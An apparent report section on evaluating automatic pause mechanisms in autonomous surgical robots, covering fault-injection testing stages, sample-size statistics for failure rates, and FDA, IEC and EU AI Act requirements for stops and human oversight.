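Harm after the stop is harder to measure because both the fault and the pause can injure the patient. Two extra kinds of test run would help separate their effects. In one, the team triggers a pause at a random moment when nothing is wrong, so any extra damage must come from the pause. In the other, the team injects a fault but has the system record its alarm and continue, which shows what would have happened without a pause. The guidewire experiment included neither kind of run.

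Phantoms suit such comparisons well. Kilmer and colleagues point out that a team can make the same tumour phantom many times, so runs with and without a pause can start from the same anatomy.

The results determine how much harm needless pauses can do before the mechanism causes more harm than it prevents. With the wrist view, FoMo-FD had a 95.6% detection rate and a 2.5% false alarm rate. If every real alarm prevents an injury, then in 1,000 operations of which 1% would fail, the pause prevents about 9.6 injuries and needlessly interrupts about 25 operations. It does more good than harm if fewer than about 39% of the needless pauses cause an equally serious injury. That limit falls as the robot becomes more reliable, to about 4% if only 0.1% of operations would fail.

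### From simulation to patients

Each stage of testing answers questions that the stage before it could not.

| Stage | What it can test | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of faults and combinations of faults | Whether real images and tissue trigger the same alarms |
| Phantoms | The same fault on identical anatomy, with a CT scan of the damage | How living tissue reacts to the fault and the pause |
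| Excised tissue | Real texture and differences between organs | Effects of breathing, circulation and a long wait |
| Live animals | Whether the safe state stays safe during breathing and bleeding | Rare failures, or the full range of human anatomy |
| Real supervisors in simulated operations | Missed errors and the time needed to take over | Their attention after months without a problem |
| Patients | False alarms and natural failures in practice | Responses to dangerous faults that nobody may inject |

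Success at one stage of testing doesn't guarantee success at the next. The guidewire robot's failure predictor gave near-perfect warnings in simulation but unreliable ones on physical models. The team therefore has to recalibrate the warning threshold at each stage and then test it on new runs, because it will look better than it is on the runs used to set it.

Testing is harder for cancer surgery because ordinary laboratory pigs have no tumours and cadavers with suitable tumours are rare. Kilmer and colleagues mention two substitutes. One is the Oncopig, a genetically modified pig in which researchers can induce a tumour at a chosen site. The other is an imitation kidney tumour made from agarose, a firm gel, for use in living animals and excised organs. Another group has cast kidney phantoms with fluid flowing through them, which a team could use to try out a bleeding alarm before testing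 it in animals.

Before the robot operates on patients, its failure detector could run while surgeons perform the same operation by teleoperation, recording when it would have paused the operation without pausing it. This would give an estimate of false alarms in living patients at little risk to them, but a rough one, because the detector would be scoring a surgeon's movements instead of the robot's own.

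When a test includes supervisors, they should be surgeons who did not develop the system. They should not know when a fault will occur, and most runs should have no fault. Otherwise, the surgeons will be far more alert than in an ordinary operation.

### How many successes are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each operation, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

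p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The kidney and gallbladder systems each succeeded in all eight procedures, which gives an upper limit of 31% on the failure rate. A robot that failed in almost a third of operations would still complete eight in a row about one time in twenty. For large n, the limit after n successes in a row is close to 3/n, so showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row.

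| Failure rate to rule out | Operations needed with no failures | Operations needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Requiring 299 successes without a failure would also reject many good systems. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing, and even one with a rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance. Allowing one failure in 473 operations is fairer, but the team has to choose that rule before the trial starts. If it extends the trial each time a failure occurs, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

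The same calculation applies to detecting faults. FoMo-FD caught nine of ten frozen cameras on the real robot, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%. Showing a rate of at least 95% for each of 20 fault types takes 59 detections in a row per type, or 1,180 in total. Pooling the types would take fewer runs but could hide a fault type that the detector never catches.

### Why 77 cuts are not 77 trials

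The kidney robot made 77 successful cuts in its eight resections. If each cut were an independent trial, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 3.8%, which looks much better than 31%.

But the cuts in one resection share the same tissue and the same patient-specific network. If the network misjudges that patient's anatomy, it may do so for every cut, and each cut changes the tissue for the next. A common approximation for such data is

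effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where n is the number of cuts, m is the average number per resection (here 9.6), and r measures how strongly the results within a resection are correlated. With r = 0, the 77 cuts count as 77 trials. With r = 0.1 they are worth about 41, with r = 0.5 about 14, and with r = 1 only eight. The experiment can't reveal which value is right, because no cut failed.

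Even if the cuts were independent, counting them would not lower the limit on the operation's failure rate. The 3.8% limit is for a single cut, and a patient needs every cut to succeed. At 3.8% per cut, the chance of at least one failure in 9.6 cuts is 31%, the same limit that the eight resections give directly.

Even eight may be too high, since the phantoms were copies of only four patients' kidneys. If results on the same anatomy always matched, the experiment would amount to four trials and the limit would be 53%. Tests of supervisors have the same problem. Twenty surgeons who each respond to 15 alarms do not provide 300 independent trials, because a surgeon who misunderstands one alarm may well misunderstand the others.

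### The FDA's position

The FDA has not yet published guidance on how to test an automated surgical system's stops. Its draft guidance of September 2026 covers robotically assisted surgical devices, which let surgeons control and move instruments through small incisions (FDA, *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*). According to *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026), the draft includes criteria for delay, instrument motion, position control, software and training. Several of these factors affect a robot's stopping distance, whether a surgeon or software controls it.

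The draft does not cover autonomous systems, although Medmarc reports that the FDA considers some of the recommendations potentially relevant to them. The boundary may be unclear, because Medmarc describes the devices in scope as teleoperated but also as under a practitioner's "direct control or supervision". A supervisor watches the kidney robot and approves its plans, so its developers could argue that the second description fits. The FDA would probably disagree, since the draft excludes autonomous systems.

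The testing requirements are not settled even for teleoperated robots. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want the final version of the FDA's guidance to address questions about animal testing and simulation.

The FDA has scheduled a public workshop on autonomy and remote operation for 2 and 3 December 2026. In its announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), the agency invites manufacturers, clinicians and patients to share their experience to help it evaluate benefits and risks. According to Medmarc, the topics include terminology, technical considerations and future policy.

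Heather Agler, deputy director of the FDA office for surgical and infection control devices, warns in a set of slides from August that a device may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it (*Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler 2026). She also lists the risks of automation bias, loss of situational awareness and failure to adapt to unusual anatomy. A self-initiated pause should address most of these problems.

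Her suggested mitigations include bench tests, animal and clinical studies, human factors testing (which studies how people use a device) and validation of the algorithm. These are all tests, not design features such as a pause. A manufacturer could follow the whole list and learn that its robot acts too quickly for the supervisor, but would still have to decide what to do about it.

These robots still need review, even without dedicated guidance. Many moderate-risk devices reach the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. Agler notes that adding autonomy may move a device into the class that requires premarket approval, where the manufacturer has to show safety and effectiveness. Which route applies could matter a lot for stop mechanisms, because a manufacturer may have little reason to add more of them if the existing device used for comparison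 has only an emergency stop and fault stops.

The FDA is also considering how to regulate devices built on generative AI, which could eventually include some surgical policies. Its August 2026 discussion paper suggests basing scrutiny on a device's clinical significance and autonomy, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper does not set FDA policy. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency is considering accepting more uncertainty before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterwards.

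The sample sizes above make some reliance on monitoring unavoidable, because few manufacturers could run 2,995 operations before launch. But monitoring finds a weakness only after it has affected patients. It seems a reasonable way to measure rare failures and a poor substitute for fault injection, which can expose many weaknesses without involving patients.

### Fallback modes in closed-loop devices

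Agler lists the FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control among the existing guidance that may apply to autonomous devices. It covers devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust the treatment automatically, as some ventilators and insulin pumps do. A central part of its approach is the fallback mode, a planned state for when the device can no longer control the treatment safely, for example because a sensor has come loose. The manufacturer should plan what triggers the fallback, what the device does in it and how the user is alerted.

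If a surgical robot loses its camera, a fallback could stop the arms, switch off the cutting current and alert the surgeon. The manufacturer would then test each transition, including one in which the surgeon doesn't respond.

The comparison fails because the two devices have different fallback options. An insulin pump that loses its glucose sensor can often return to a preset insulin rate, which is an established treatment in itself. A surgical robot halfway through an artery has no equivalent and would need a different fallback mode for each phase of the operation.

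An insulin pump can often recognise that its sensor has stopped sending data, but in surgery a fallback triggered only by lost or implausible signals would be another fault stop and would miss a tumour recorded in the wrong place. The guidance is therefore a good model for planning a safe state but a weaker one for deciding when to enter it. It also may not formally cover a robot that controls a blade's position rather than a physiological variable.

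### The international standard

IEC 80601-2-77 is the international standard for robotically assisted surgical equipment. The draft of a new edition, the IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), covers the equipment's basic safety and essential performance, including its interfaces. It excludes radiotherapy equipment, so it does not cover robots such as the CyberKnife.

The standard supplements IEC 60601-1, the general standard for electrical medical equipment, which has its own rules for emergency stops. If a device needs one, the manufacturer must be able to rely on the operator to be close enough and react fast enough to prevent harm. A single action must stop the movement without creating a new hazard, and the device must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it.

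The rule about reaction time is hard for an automated system to meet. In the worst case, a supervisor of the kidney robot might have only 0.6 seconds to react, and might see nothing wrong at all. A manufacturer could hardly rely on the button alone for that hazard and would need some other protection. A self-initiated pause is an obvious candidate, though these rules for emergency stops do not require one.

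### The EU AI Act after the Omnibus

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. The overseer must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

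A button that locked the robot's arms but left a live electrosurgical tip in the tissue would probably not satisfy this requirement. But Article 14 is about a stop that a person triggers. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust. These could include a pause that the system starts itself, but the article does not require one.

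Whether these duties apply to a surgical robot depends on its software and its risk class. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a medical device is high-risk if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and the device needs an independent assessment under EU medical device law. Most AI-enabled devices need one. A learned policy that moves a scalpel would almost certainly count as high-risk, while a robot that follows a fixed milling program may contain no AI as the Act defines it.

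The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It kept medical devices under the high-risk rules but postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The trade association MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) expresses disappointment, because the industry had wanted to meet the AI requirements through medical device law alone. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that only machinery received that kind of treatment.

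The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A failure detector that can halt a surgical robot should still count, because a failure it misses could injure the patient.

Cuatrecasas explains that if a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties unless the design changes significantly. This may discourage manufacturers from adding an AI-based pause to an older robot after August 2028, because the change could make the robot subject to the high-risk duties.

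The rules could change again before then. Taylor Wessing describes a pending European Commission proposal to make medical device law the main framework and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. The organisations that assess devices may not be ready. Team-NB, which represents them, complains that legislators made little use of almost two years in which they could have enabled countries to authorise assessors under the Act.

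### Proposals for assurance

Regulators leave much of the detail to manufacturers, and researchers have proposed ways to supply it. In *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that developers had put much more effort into making robots capable than into helping surgeons verify what the robots do. Current robots in these fields typically carry out a plan without independently checking that the registration is still valid.

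Neither software nor people have been reliable enough at verifying registration. Cho and colleagues cite an automated method that failed in over 6% of cases, even in the narrow application its developers designed it for. In their own study of robotic spine surgery, users who compared a 3-D model with 2-D X-ray images could judge the size of errors better than chance, but not well enough to verify the registration.

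Combining the two checks might work better. If software missed 6% of bad registrations and a surgeon independently missed 30% (an invented figure), only 1.8% would get past both. But if the surgeon looks less carefully when the software reports no problem, the combined miss rate could approach 6%. A test should therefore measure the two checks together.

Cho and colleagues also discuss maps that show where in the surgical field a registration can be trusted, previews of the robot's next movement, and control that reduces the robot's autonomy when its confidence falls. They want assurance methods to scale with autonomy, much as the levels for self-driving cars define what the driver has to do. A surgical scale would also have to assign responsibility for noticing failures.

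*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* recommends standard clinical trial metrics for both the AI software and how people work with it. *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery* (2026), a news article from the study's publisher, adds that the researchers want changes to licensing and to monitoring after approval, because a robot that keeps learning may no longer match the version regulators reviewed. After every policy update, the stop mechanism should at least be recalibrated and put through the fault injection tests again, since its old threshold came from the old policy's runs.

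### Should a self-initiated pause be mandatory?

The best argument for requiring an automatic pause is that a supervisor can't stop an error she can't see, or one that is over before she reacts. Without a rule, manufacturers might set the threshold for a pause too high or leave the pause out, because surgeons notice every false alarm and may blame the manufacturer, but nobody can identify the patients a pause saved from injury. A rule could also require manufacturers to log every pause, which would supply much of the missing evidence on how often pauses help.

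Prescribing one design would be a mistake, however, because the useful signals differ widely between procedures. A bone drill can monitor force. A white paper from SAGES, a society of American gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, describes powered staplers that sense tissue compression and energy devices that respond to the tissue's electrical resistance. Requiring a camera-based detector would add little to such tools. Requiring every robot to freeze could also injure patients when the safest option is to finish a stitch.

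The technology is also too immature to write into law, as the uneven results of FoMo-FD and the guidewire predictor suggest. If the law required only that a system be able to pause, a manufacturer could comply with a detector that almost never triggers. A mandatory pause could also falsely reassure the surgeon about errors that leave no detectable signal.

A better rule would require protection and evidence but leave the design open. For each irreversible action, the manufacturer would list the errors that could lead to it and the measurement that should reveal each error in time. It would report the detection rate, false alarm rate, delay and harm after stopping, with the number of independent trials behind each figure. If no measurement can reveal an error in time, the manufacturer would have to say so and provide another protection, such as an independent scan before the cut. If no other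 protection is available, a surgeon should perform that step unless the manufacturer can show that the robot does it at least as safely without a pause.
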